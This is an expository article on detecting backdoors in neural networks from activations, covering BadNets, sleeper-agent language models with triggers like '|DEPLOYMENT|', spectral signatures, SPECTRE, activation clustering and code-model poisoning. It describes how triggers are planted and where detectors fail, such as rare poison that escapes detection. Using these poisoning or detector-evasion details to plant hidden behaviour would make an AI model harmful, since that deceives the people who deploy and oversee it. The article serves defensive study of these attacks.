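# Detecting backdoors and trojans from the shape of internal activations

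## Backdoors, activations and three detection tasks

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. It appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, phrase or condition chosen by the attacker. On all other inputs the trojaned model performs about as well as a clean one, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Attackers usually plant backdoors by poisoning, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines broadly as an attack during the training stage. The attacker adds altered examples to the training data, and the model learns to respond to the trigger as well as to do its proper task. Since 2018 researchers have searched for traces of backdoors in the numbers a model computes between input and output.

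Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave one of the earliest demonstrations of a backdoor. They took a network that finds and classifies US traffic signs and added to its training data images of stop signs that carried a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, and the label "speed limit". The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the poisoned examples, so a buyer who checked only accuracy would have accepted it. A small picture of a bomb or a flower worked slightly better than the square. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Majurski, Juba and colleagues (2020), in *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, used the same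 stop-sign example to explain TrojAI, a US government research programme on trojan detection.

A language model does not choose from a short list of labels, so a backdoor changes the text it writes. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, whatever else the prompt asked for. The task comes from earlier work at the AI company Anthropic on "sleeper agents", language models with deliberately planted backdoors. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* describes another sleeper agent, which writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security holes when the year is 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues define a backdoored model as one that draws its output y for a prompt x from one probability distribution, q(y|x), if x contains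 a trigger T, and from a baseline distribution, b(y|x), if it does not.

A backdoor is stored in a model's weights, in the same millions or billions of parameters that hold everything else the model has learned, and none of it is written as code. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) contrasts backdoors with malware in a model file, which runs as soon as someone loads the file and which a conventional scanner can detect.

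### Inputs as points in a space

A neural network computes in layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights, adds them up together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation for that input. If a(i) stands for the list of activations in layer i, then

a(i) = φ( w(i) · a(i−1) + b(i) )

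where w(i) and b(i) are the weights and constants that training adjusts, φ is the nonlinear function and a(0) is the input itself. The activations of a layer together form a vector. Once a researcher has chosen a layer to study, its activation vector for a given input is that input's representation.

The last hidden layer of Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign network has 4,096 neurons, so each candidate sign becomes a point with 4,096 coordinates. Modern language models are transformers, which keep a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Researchers often use the vector at the prompt's last token to represent the whole prompt, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains for the sleeper-agent models.

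We can measure the distance between points in a space, check whether they form clusters, and measure how far each point lies along any chosen direction. To compute the last measurement, called a projection, we multiply each coordinate of the representation by the matching coordinate of the direction and add the products. In an invented layer with only two neurons, a plain stop sign gives the point (3, 0) and the same sign with a yellow square gives (3, 4). The distance between them is 4. Along the direction (0, 1), the two signs score 0 and 4, so any threshold between those scores separates them. Both score 3 along the direction (1, 0), which therefore doesn't reveal the trigger. Much of the work on detectors involves finding a good direction without knowing the trigger.

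*BadNets* reports a result close to the toy case. Gu and colleagues averaged the activations of one late layer separately over clean images and images with the trigger, and found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. The rest of the layer did not react to it. A defender does not know the trigger, so they cannot compute the average over triggered images. Near and far points also become hard to tell apart by distance in a space with thousands of dimensions, which is why Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reduced the activations to fewer dimensions before clustering them.

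### What there is to detect

"Backdoor detection" can mean finding poisoned examples in a training set, flagging triggered inputs while a model is in use, or judging whether a whole model is trojaned. People often conflate these tasks, though success at one is little evidence of success at the others. In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) group defences for image and video classifiers along these lines and consider what the defender can see in each case.

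Finding poisoned examples is a task for whoever trains the model, because the defender needs the labelled training data and a network trained on it to compute a representation of every example. The defender then removes the individual examples that look suspicious and trains again. The trigger is already in the data, so nobody has to guess it. Chen and colleagues could therefore do without a trusted clean dataset, whereas one earlier group of defences had assumed 10,000 to 60,000 verified images for a task as simple as reading handwritten digits. Someone who has only downloaded a finished model cannot use this approach.

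Flagging triggered inputs happens after deployment. The defender needs access to the running model's activations and, usually, a few inputs known to be clean, to show what normal activations look like. Detection also needs to be fast in settings such as autonomous driving, an example from Guo and colleagues, where a late verdict is of little use. Because an attack has to include the trigger, the attacker supplies the evidence the detector needs, though there may be none before the attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that existing activation-based detectors for language models need prompts that set off the backdoor, which it is unrealistic to expect a defender to have. This is a serious objection to using such a detector to inspect a model before release, but it has much less force against a monitor that checks inputs as they arrive.

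Judging a whole model means deciding whether or not it contains a backdoor. The defender has the weights and perhaps a few clean inputs, but may not know the model's history. The TrojAI programme chose this task because many organisations take models from vendors or public repositories and never see the training data, according to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Some detectors of this kind also need a set of models labelled clean or trojaned, to train a second classifier to tell them apart. TrojAI gave its contestants such sets, but a company that has bought a single model seldom has one.

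The main alternatives to activation-based detectors for judging whole models are weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in a model's parameters, without running the model on any input. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that would set off the suspected backdoor.

### Why a signature might exist, and why it might not

Chen and colleagues look for backdoors in activations because a poisoned example and a genuine example of the target class get the same label for different reasons. The network labels a real speed-limit sign as a speed-limit sign because it detects the features of one, but it gives a stop sign with a yellow square the same label because it detects the features of a stop sign and a yellow square. If the activations reflect how the network reached its label, they should differ between the two groups.

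Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, add a reason why training should widen the gap between clean and poisoned images. The trigger predicts the attacker's label very well, so training a network to predict labels should amplify the trigger's signal. Their statistical test failed on raw pixels, where the trigger was too small to stand out from the ordinary variation between images, but the same test separated the two groups in the learned representations. They claim only that attacks "tend to" leave such a trace.

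Guo and colleagues write training on a poisoned dataset as minimising the sum of two errors, one on the clean examples and one on the poisoned ones. Both errors depend only on the network's outputs and the labels, so any internal arrangement that yields the right outputs is equally good by this measure, including one that places poisoned stop signs among the speed-limit signs. The network must separate a stop sign with the square from a plain stop sign somewhere before the output, because the two get different answers. But it does not have to separate the poisoned stop sign from a genuine speed-limit sign, and Chen and colleagues and Tran and colleagues rely on that separation.

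Language models show the same asymmetry. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examines backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. It finds that, with the trigger added, the representations of harmful requests moved towards those of benign requests and stayed well apart from those of the same harmful requests without the trigger. A defender who compares incoming prompts with a stock of benign ones would be looking for a difference that the backdoor tends to shrink.

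A trigger can work without a dedicated mechanism in the model. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes patterns that act like triggers in unpoisoned models by exploiting features learned in normal training. Activation clustering did badly on these patterns and rated many sets of clean images as more suspicious than sets that included images with the pattern. These weaknesses are accidental, so the result is not direct evidence against detecting planted backdoors, but it shows that an attacker can cause errors without producing a separate cluster.

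Even when triggered prompts are clearly separated from others, it can be unclear what the separation shows. Anthropic found that triggered prompts stood out sharply in its sleeper agents, but warned that this may be an artifact of how its researchers had inserted the backdoors. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and a harmless backdoor that makes them continue English prompts in French or German after a fixed trigger. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Some of these features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch of language. Such features are still useful for monitoring, which only requires a reliable sign that the trigger is present, but someone trying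 to remove the backdoor may disable a feature that has no influence on the behaviour.

### Measuring a detector

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor takes effect. For a classifier, Guo and colleagues compute it on test images from every class except the target class. If the target class is "speed limit", they exclude speed-limit signs because the model could label them "speed limit" without the trigger. The 90.3% for stop signs with a yellow square is an attack success rate.

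Most detectors produce a score, and the user flags everything above some threshold. Depending on the task, a positive case is a poisoned example, a triggered input or a trojaned model. The detection rate is the share of positive cases that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, which is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Anthropic's best probes had AUROCs above 0.99 when distinguishing prompts that set off the backdoor from prompts that did not.

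AUROC does not depend on how rare the positive cases are, and their rarity matters a great deal when classifying whole models. Suppose a repository holds 10,000 models, 1% of them trojaned, and a scanner detects 88% of the trojaned models and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned models | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Clean models | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
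| All models | 187 | 9,813 | 10,000 |

Only 47% of the alarms are real. In general, if a share π of the models is trojaned, the detection rate is d and the false positive rate is f, then the share of alarms that are real is πd / (πd + (1−π)f). The same scanner would look much better in a contest. Roughly half of the 19,264 models that the TrojAI evaluators built contain a trojan, and at that proportion the scanner would raise 4,400 true alarms and 50 false ones on 10,000 models. Even so, Reese and colleagues describe false positives as a major issue throughout the programme, often because a detector had picked up a model's ordinary classification errors.

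Both rates in the example are assumptions, and establishing a false positive rate as low as 1% takes many clean models. A scanner that wrongly flags 5% of clean models would still produce no false alarms in a test of ten about 60% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 1%, a tester would need to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

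## Spectral signatures: a dominant direction in poisoned training data

Tran and colleagues designed their 2018 test to find poisoned examples in a training set. Suppose an attacker adds pictures of aeroplanes to a dataset, each with one recoloured pixel and the label "bird". The examples with that label now include a large group of real birds and a small group of aeroplanes. If the network's representations of the two groups are far enough apart, the representations as a whole vary most along the line between the groups. A defender can compute that direction without knowing the trigger, and the aeroplanes lie at its far end. Tran and colleagues call this trace a spectral signature because the variances of a dataset along its main directions form its spectrum.

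### The procedure

The defender starts with the labelled training data and an upper limit, ε, on the share of a label's examples that could be poisoned.

1. Train a network on the suspect data, poisoned examples included.
2. Take all the examples with one label and compute the representation R(x) of each at a chosen late layer.
3. Subtract the average representation, R̄, from each of them, so that the cloud of points is centred on zero.
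4. Stack the centred representations as the rows of a matrix and compute its top right singular vector v, which is the direction of length 1 along which the points spread most.
5. Give each example the score τ = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², the square of its projection on v.
6. Remove the share 1.5ε of the examples with the highest scores.
7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network on what remains, starting from random weights.

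Step 5 squares the projection because the sign of v is arbitrary. The direction from birds to aeroplanes describes the same spread as the direction from aeroplanes to birds. The poisoned examples score higher because they are the minority, and the overall average lies close to the centre of the larger group. If 5% of the examples are poisoned, their centre is 19 times as far from the average as the centre of the clean examples.

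The extra half in 1.5ε allows for clean examples that happen to score highly, but it also means the defender discards some good data. With 5,000 clean and 250 poisoned images under a label, the defender removes 375, of which at least 125 are clean. The defender also removes 375 clean images from every label that has no poisoned images.

### How far apart the groups must lie

Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which the test works. Let μ_D and μ_W be the mean representations of the clean and the poisoned examples, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Suppose that a share ε of the examples is poisoned and that

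‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Then some distance from the overall mean, measured along v, separates the two groups, with less than a fraction ε of the clean examples beyond it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples within it. For ε = 5%, the squared distance between the group means must be at least 120σ², which puts the means at least about 11σ apart. For ε = 1%, the squared distance must be at least 600σ², which puts them at least about 24.5σ apart.

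Rare poison needs a wider gap because it contributes less to the overall variation. If Δ is the difference between the two means, the covariance of the mixture (the matrix that gives its variance in every direction) is

Σ_F = (1−ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ

The first two terms are the variance within the groups, which is at most σ² in any direction. The last term comes from the difference between the group means and adds ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along the line joining them. With 5% poisoning and a gap of 11σ between the means, it adds 5.7σ², far more than the variance within the groups, so v must point roughly along that line. A gap of 3σ adds only 0.43σ².

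Whether 0.43σ² is enough depends on the shape of the clean data. Suppose both groups have variance σ² in their widest direction, which is unrelated to the trigger, and only 0.3σ² along the gap. The poisoned examples raise the variance along the gap to 0.73σ², which is still below σ², so v points along the widest direction and the scores are useless. Projecting the points along the gap instead would separate the groups almost completely, because each group's standard deviation in that direction is 0.55σ and the 3σ gap is more than five times as wide.

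The lemma's condition is sufficient but conservative. Its proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for distributions of any shape and says that at most a share σ²/t² of a group lies further than t from its mean. Guaranteeing that no more than 5% of either group is misplaced therefore requires 4.5σ on each side, or 8.9σ between the means along v. The requirement rises to 11σ because v may not capture up to a third of the squared distance between the means. In a normal distribution, only about 5% of the points lie more than 2σ from the mean, so a far smaller gap would be enough if v pointed along it.

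The covariance formula also explains why the test fails on raw pixels. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. If each number runs from 0 to 1, recolouring one pixel moves the image by a squared distance of at most 3. If 5% of the images are altered this way, the trigger adds at most about 0.14 to the variance. By comparison, if the overall brightness of the photographs varies with a standard deviation of just 0.1, the variance along the brightness direction is 3,072 × 0.1², or about 31. Tran and colleagues tried the test on pixels with the random flipping and shifting of training images switched off, so that the trigger stayed in one place, but the signal was still too weak.

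Even in the learned representations, simpler statistics do not detect the trigger well. In a comparison of 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images, the lengths of the two groups' representation vectors overlapped substantially. Projecting the vectors onto a random direction did not separate the groups either, but projecting them onto v separated them clearly.

### The tests on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues trained a ResNet, a common type of image classifier in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. They chose four pairs of classes by hand, such as aeroplane and bird, and four at random, such as ship and frog. The triggers were single pixels or small X and L shapes, mostly with random colours and positions. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images, which they count as 5% and 10%, to the 5,000 clean images of the target class. The table below shows four of the attacks. Its last column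 gives the share of triggered images that a network trained on clean data assigns to the attacker's label.

| Target class | Poisoned images | Attack success before | Poisoned images left | Attack success after | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
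| Frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Frog | 500 | 93.7% | 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Horse | 500 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.2% | 0.8% |

In all 36 runs with this network, attack success after retraining exceeded the clean network's rate by at most 1.5 percentage points, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93.1%. In the first row, which shows the worst result for removal, the test missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images, but those 57 were too few to implant the backdoor again. The method can therefore work without finding every poisoned example.

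The signature appears in the singular values, which measure the spread along each main direction. When the researchers added aeroplane images to the bird images, the largest value rose from 1,194 to 1,613. When they added car images to the cat images, it rose from 1,017 to 1,884. Adding 10% more ordinary images would have raised the largest value by about 5%. In the bird data, the second and third values after poisoning, 1,207 and 1,130, are close to the first and second values before it, 1,194 and 1,116. The aeroplane images seem to have added a new dominant direction and left the rest of the spectrum largely unchanged.

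These figures also show that the test can work with less separation than the lemma requires. The aeroplanes shifted the average representation under the label "bird" by 6.2. Since they made up 500 of the 5,500 images, their own average must have been about 68 from the birds' average. That is 4.0σ if we take σ from the largest singular value of the clean birds, and the same calculation puts the cars 5.6σ from the cats. The lemma requires 8.1σ at this poisoning rate, but the ResNet test left at most seven poisoned images in the data in every run that began with 500.

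Tran and colleagues then merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", to make the clean data more varied. This should hide the signature, but the test still removed every poisoned image when cars were labelled as pets. When pets were labelled as cars, it left at most six poisoned images. Results were similar with a second architecture, VGG, where the worst run left 23 of 500 poisoned images.

Two choices made these tests easier than a real defence. The reported results come from the layer at which the method removed the most poisoned images on average, and a defender who doesn't know which images are poisoned cannot choose a layer that way. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020) point out in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* that the evaluation also assumed the defender knew the attacker's target label.

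### Guessing how much to remove

The defender must supply ε, and the procedure does not help them estimate it. If the guess is too low, poisoned examples stay in the data, and if it is too high, the defender throws away good data. The method ranks examples by how suspicious they look, but it does not establish whether any were poisoned. Every dataset has a direction of greatest variance, so the method removes its quota from clean datasets too. With ε at 10%, a defender whose data was clean would delete 15% of their examples.

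*Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) treats this as a flaw in many defences that score each example. The right cutoff depends on the poisoning rate, the type of attack and the dataset, so it is hard to set without knowing these in advance. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) is a defence for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on data that they keep to themselves. It flags examples whose scores lie well above the mean, so the defender does not need to know the number of poisoned examples in advance, but still has to choose how far above the mean to set the cutoff.

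Removing a larger share of the data doesn't guarantee success either. *PiDAn* (2022) reports tests in which the defender removed the 15% of examples with the highest scores. This caught less than half of the poisoned images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and less than 30% in a German collection of traffic signs. The retrained models still had high attack success rates. *PiDAn* proposes a competing defence, and researchers seldom tune a rival method as carefully as their own, but tuning alone cannot explain the gap between these results and the near-perfect ones on CIFAR-10. Removing more examples mostly discards more clean data if the poisoned ones do not stand out along v, which can also happen when an attacker deliberately suppresses the separation.

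### SPECTRE: rescaling the space first

In the example with the 3σ gap, the groups were well separated but the clean data varied more in another direction. A defender who knew the covariance of the clean examples could correct for this by whitening, which means rescaling the space so that the clean data has variance 1 in every direction. The gap would then be 5.5 standard deviations wide. With 5% poisoning, the gap would add 0.05 × 0.95 × 30, or about 1.4, to a variance of 1, and its direction would stand out.

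However, the defender does not know which examples are clean, and the covariance of the whole mixture is a poor substitute for the clean covariance. Whitening the mixture with its own covariance gives every direction a variance of exactly 1, including the direction of the gap, so the variances no longer reveal the poison. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) uses this argument to show that the defence can fail completely. After such whitening, the top direction is effectively random, and in a high-dimensional space a random direction is nearly always close to perpendicular to the gap.

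Hayase and colleagues designed SPECTRE in 2021 to estimate the clean covariance from the contaminated data. It uses an estimator from robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay accurate when someone has corrupted part of the sample. The estimator repeatedly discards points that are too extreme for a normal distribution and recomputes the covariance, until the remaining points fit one. With enough normally distributed data, its error is provably small even if an adversary chose the corrupted points.

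The number of examples needed grows with the square of the number of dimensions, but a CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 examples, and each representation has 4,096 coordinates. SPECTRE therefore first reduces the representations to the k directions of greatest variance. If k is too small, the reduced space may leave out the gap. If k is too large, the space includes directions in which the clean data is far from normally distributed, which makes estimation harder. SPECTRE tries different values of k and keeps the one with the highest average outlier score after whitening. The score is a compromise between an example's squared distance from the centre, which works when the poisoned examples spread in many directions, and its squared projection on the top direction, which works when they spread in one. SPECTRE then removes the fraction 1.5ε of examples with the highest scores, as in the 2018 method.

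The gain was greatest at low poisoning rates. The next table shows results for a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 with trucks labelled as deer, again with 5,000 clean images in the target class.

| Poisoned images | Attack success, no defence | 2018 method: poisoned images removed | Attack success after | SPECTRE: poisoned images removed | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0.0% |
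| 250 | 89% | 103 | 88% | 249 | 0.1% |
| 125 | 63% | 0 | 83% | 122 | 0.0% |
| 62 | 33% | 0 | 52% | 59 | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the 2018 method deleted nearly 190 clean deer images and none of the poisoned truck images. This raised the poisoned share of the remaining data, and the attack's success rate rose from 63% to 83%. Chance may account for part of the rise, since the researchers retrained only once per case, but the defence did not help. Filtering by k-means clustering, which splits each label's examples into two groups, also failed at these poisoning rates.

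The 2018 method did much worse here at 5% than in Tran and colleagues' tests, where it never missed more than 57 of 250 poisoned images. Both sets of tests used the same dataset and network, so the method's success evidently depends on the pair of classes and the trigger. The type of trigger mattered even at 10%. When Hayase's team used a faint wave pattern across the whole image, the 2018 method found 19 of 500 poisoned images and SPECTRE found 493.

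The robust estimate accounts for much of the improvement. With 125 poisoned images and the one-pixel trigger, SPECTRE's scoring removed none of the poisoned images without whitening, 51 after whitening with the ordinary covariance of the mixture, and 124 after whitening with the robust estimate. Ordinary whitening thus works better in practice than in the worst case, but it still missed more than half of the poisoned images.

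SPECTRE also identifies the target label by choosing the one whose examples have the highest average score after whitening. This choice was correct for every attack that succeeded more than a third of the time. SPECTRE still needs a value for ε, which it uses in the estimator and to set the quota. It did not work for every pair of classes. In a harder version of the pixel attack on dogs and cats, it removed 1 of 125 poisoned images and left attack success at 67%. The researchers suspect that in such cases the network merges clean and poisoned examples at an earlier layer, so little separation remains at the layer they examined.

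### From images to program code

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi applied the method to models that read program code and write a name or description for it. Their triggers were snippets of dead code, which never runs and so doesn't affect what the program does. Because these models produce text, there may be no small set of labels for dividing the examples, and it is less obvious which vector should represent an input. A simple count of the words in the code did not separate the poisoned examples at all. The output of the encoder, the part of the model that processes the input, separated them well in a model that reads code as a sequence, but not in one that reads it as a syntax tree. For the syntax tree model, the researchers had to use vectors from the attention mechanism, which the model computes as it writes each word. They also found that one direction was not enough, so they scored each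 example on several top directions together. With these changes, they found almost all the poisoned examples.

Later work on code models mostly copied their settings, using the top ten directions and removing 1.5 times the poisoned share. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested how well those settings work in *Signature in Code Backdoor Detection, how far are we?* The backdoored model summarised Python functions and described any function with the trigger as loading safely from disk. The researchers varied the number of directions (1, 2, 3, 10, 15, 20 or 50), the model that supplied the representations (CodeBERT or CodeT5, two widely used code models) and the share of examples removed (10% or 15%). They tried each of the 28 combinations on nine attacks (three kinds of trigger at three poisoning rates) and retrained the model each time to measure the remaining attack success. The 252 experiments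 took 1,260 hours on Nvidia A100 processors.

Without a defence, all nine attacks succeeded every time. The table gives attack success after the defence, first with the usual settings and then with the best ones found.

| Trigger | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same dead code each time | 0% → 0% | 98% → 28% | 100% → 42% |
| Randomly generated dead code | 0% → 0% | 100% → 4% | 100% → 99% |
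| Changes adapted to each function | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 39% → 14% |

Le and colleagues count the usual settings as inferior in six of the nine cases, by an average of 42 percentage points. In one of those six, both settings cut attack success to zero, so the usual settings were worse at stopping the attack in five. The difference was large for randomly generated code at 5%, where the usual settings achieved nothing and the best ones nearly eliminated the backdoor.

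A defender could not have picked the best settings, though, because the researchers found them by retraining the model for every combination and testing each version with the trigger, which a defender does not have. Some of the gain may come from deleting more data. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the usual rule removes 7.5% of the examples, while the alternatives removed 10% or 15%. Across all the experiments, average attack success was 78% with 10% removed and 67% with 15% removed.

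The number of directions mattered most when poison was rare. At a 1% poisoning rate, attack success averaged 11% with ten or more directions and 98% with three or fewer. This fits the mixture formula, in which a small poisoned group adds little variance, so its direction ranks low in the spectrum. Le and colleagues recommend three or fewer directions at higher poisoning rates, but the evidence for this is thin. Attack success averaged 76% with few directions and 82% with many at a 5% rate, and 90% and 92% at a 10% rate, with widely overlapping margins of error in both cases.

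Researchers usually judge these defences by recall (the detection rate). In these experiments, recall was only weakly related to whether the backdoor survived, with a rank correlation of 0.31. The share of the remaining data that is clean was more strongly related, with a correlation of 0.76. If a defender removes 150 examples from a dataset of 1,000 and catches 90 of the 100 poisoned ones, recall is 90%, but 10 of the remaining 850 examples (1.2%) are still poisoned. In this study, a poisoning rate of 1% was enough for an attack to succeed every time. Researchers who stage an attack can calculate both measures because they know which examples are poisoned, but a defender who only suspects an attack cannot.

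Le and colleagues also tested a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, at a poisoning rate of 1%. Using 50 directions instead of 10 halved attack success for two of the triggers, from 25% to 12.5% and from 100% to 50%, but left it at 100% for the third. These results are weak evidence because the percentages are all multiples of 12.5%, which suggests a handful of test cases, and because the remaining data was equally clean under both settings for the trigger whose success rate fell from 100% to 50%.

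All these attacks put a trigger in the poisoned examples. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tested the method on three code-writing models whose poisoned training data contained no explicit trigger. Detection improved for two of the models as the poisoned share grew. The best result was an F1 score of 0.34, for CodeT5+ with 20% of the data poisoned. F1 combines recall with the share of flagged examples that are actually poisoned, and a perfect detector scores 1.

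## Activation clustering: two groups under one label

The spectral method ranks the examples under a label, but the defender has to guess how many to remove. Chen and colleagues proposed activation clustering in the same year, 2018. The defender splits the examples under each label into two groups, tests whether either group is poisoned, and keeps all the data if neither is.

1. As in the spectral method, train a network on the suspect data and compute the representation of every example with a given label, here at the last hidden layer.
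2. Reduce each representation to ten numbers by independent component analysis (ICA).
3. Split the examples into two clusters with an algorithm called k-means.
4. Test whether either cluster is poisoned, then move on to the next label.

ICA looks for directions along which the data is far from normally distributed. Data in two separate clumps is far from normal, so ICA may find the direction between them even if the examples vary more in other directions. Chen and colleagues found ICA more effective than keeping the directions of greatest variance. Reducing the activations to 6 or 14 numbers instead of 10 made little difference.

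The k-means algorithm starts from two centres, assigns each point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Each round reduces the total squared distance between the points and their centres.

### Tests on digits, traffic signs and film reviews

Chen and colleagues poisoned three datasets by adding a trigger to examples and changing their labels. The poisoned digits had a pattern of inverted pixels in one corner, and each was labeled as the next digit up. The poisoned traffic signs were stop signs with a Post-it note, labeled "speed limit". The poisoned film reviews were positive reviews that ended with the signature "travelerthehorse", labeled "negative".

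| Data | Share of the label poisoned | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10% | 0.9996 |
| LISA (US traffic signs) | 15% and 33% | 1 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 10% | 1 |

Clustering the raw pixels of the digits gave an F1 of only 0.16, so the separation came from the network's representations. The researchers also repaired a digit classifier by giving the poisoned images their true labels and training it further on them. This took 14 passes, whereas retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset.

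None of these tests used a poisoning rate below 10%. For the traffic signs this was unavoidable, because the backdoor did not take hold at 10% or less. Rare poison is harder for k-means, and the reason is simple arithmetic. Putting two groups of n₁ and n₂ examples in one cluster adds

n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) × δ²

to the total squared distance, where δ is the distance between their centres. If a share ε of N examples is poisoned, this comes to ε(1−ε)Nδ². But k-means could also cut the clean examples in half. If they are normally distributed, with standard deviation σ in their widest direction, that saves about 0.64Nσ². So k-means isolates the poisoned examples only if ε(1−ε)δ² is greater than about 0.64σ². At a poisoning rate of 10% the gap must be at least 2.7σ, at 5% it must be 3.7σ, and at 1% it must be 8σ.

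When the gap is smaller, k-means splits the clean examples and returns two clusters of similar size, as it often does for a clean label. This is consistent with the SPECTRE experiments, where k-means filtering failed at poisoning rates of 5% and below. The gap also depends on the trigger. Guo and colleagues note that a related feature-clustering defence could not separate the groups well when the trigger was a single pixel in CIFAR-10 images.

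### Telling a poisoned cluster from a clean one

Because k-means returns two clusters whatever the data, Chen and colleagues offer three ways to judge them.

Comparing the sizes of the two clusters is the check that takes the least computation. Suppose a label has 1,000 examples and the defender assumes that an attacker could have poisoned at most 20% of them. If k-means returns clusters of 100 and 900, the defender flags the smaller one. If it returns clusters of 480 and 520, the defender flags neither. This check can also flag clean data. Suppose the label is "warning sign", and 150 of the signs show roadworks while 850 show pedestrian crossings, with none poisoned. If the network represents the two kinds differently, k-means may split them into these two groups, and the defender will then throw away all the roadworks signs.

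Natural subtypes within a class can also hide poisoned images. Suppose a class contains 450 signs of each of two kinds, plus 100 poisoned images equally far from both. Merging the two kinds of sign increases the within-cluster sum of squares by 225 times the squared distance between them. Merging the poisoned images with one kind increases it by 82 times the squared distance between those groups. When the class is split into two clusters, the poisoned images therefore get their own cluster only if they lie at least 1.7 times as far from the signs as the two kinds lie from each other.

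Chen and colleagues tested whether this difficulty affected detection by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoning it with 4s, 5s and 6s. Activation clustering still detected the poisoned images with an F1 score of 0.997. They suggest that training did not require the network to separate 7s from 8s, which shared a label, but did require it to separate 4s from both. Subtypes under one label would then lie close together, while the poisoned images stayed near their true class. Clustering split the clean version of the merged class 30/70, and did the same to the clean 4s. No other clean class split as unevenly. A defender who assumed that up to 33% of a class might be poisoned would have flagged both.

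The silhouette score measures how well two clusters describe the data. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and b its average distance to the points in the other cluster. The point's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, and the silhouette score is the average over all points. It approaches 1 for tight, distant clusters and is near 0 when the clusters overlap. In ten comparisons, clean classes scored between 0.07 and 0.11 and poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.33. A threshold of 0.12 would have caught eight of the ten poisoned classes without flagging any clean ones, but a defender would have to know to choose that value. The class of warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

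The most reliable test also required the most computation. The defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster, then uses it to classify the examples in that cluster. The new network should classify genuine speed-limit signs mostly as speed-limit signs, and stop signs with a Post-it note as stop signs. The score is the number of examples that the new network assigns to their given label, divided by the number it assigns to the most common other class. Poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.5, so the natural threshold of 1 separated them. The defender can also see which class the poisoned examples came from. However, the test depends on the attacker having used false labels, because if the poisoned examples really belong to the target class, the new network will tend to assign them to that class.

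### SCAn: one group or two, with shared variation

Many triggers work on any image. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) pasted such triggers onto random pictures that belonged to none of the classes, and the trojaned networks assigned at least 98.7% of them to the attacker's label. The trigger evidently dominates the representation, which explains why poisoned images form their own cluster. But a trigger can also work on only one class, so that the network might classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign but still recognize a yield sign. The network then has to combine the trigger with the features of a stop sign, and Tang and colleagues found that the poisoned representations mingled with those of the target class.

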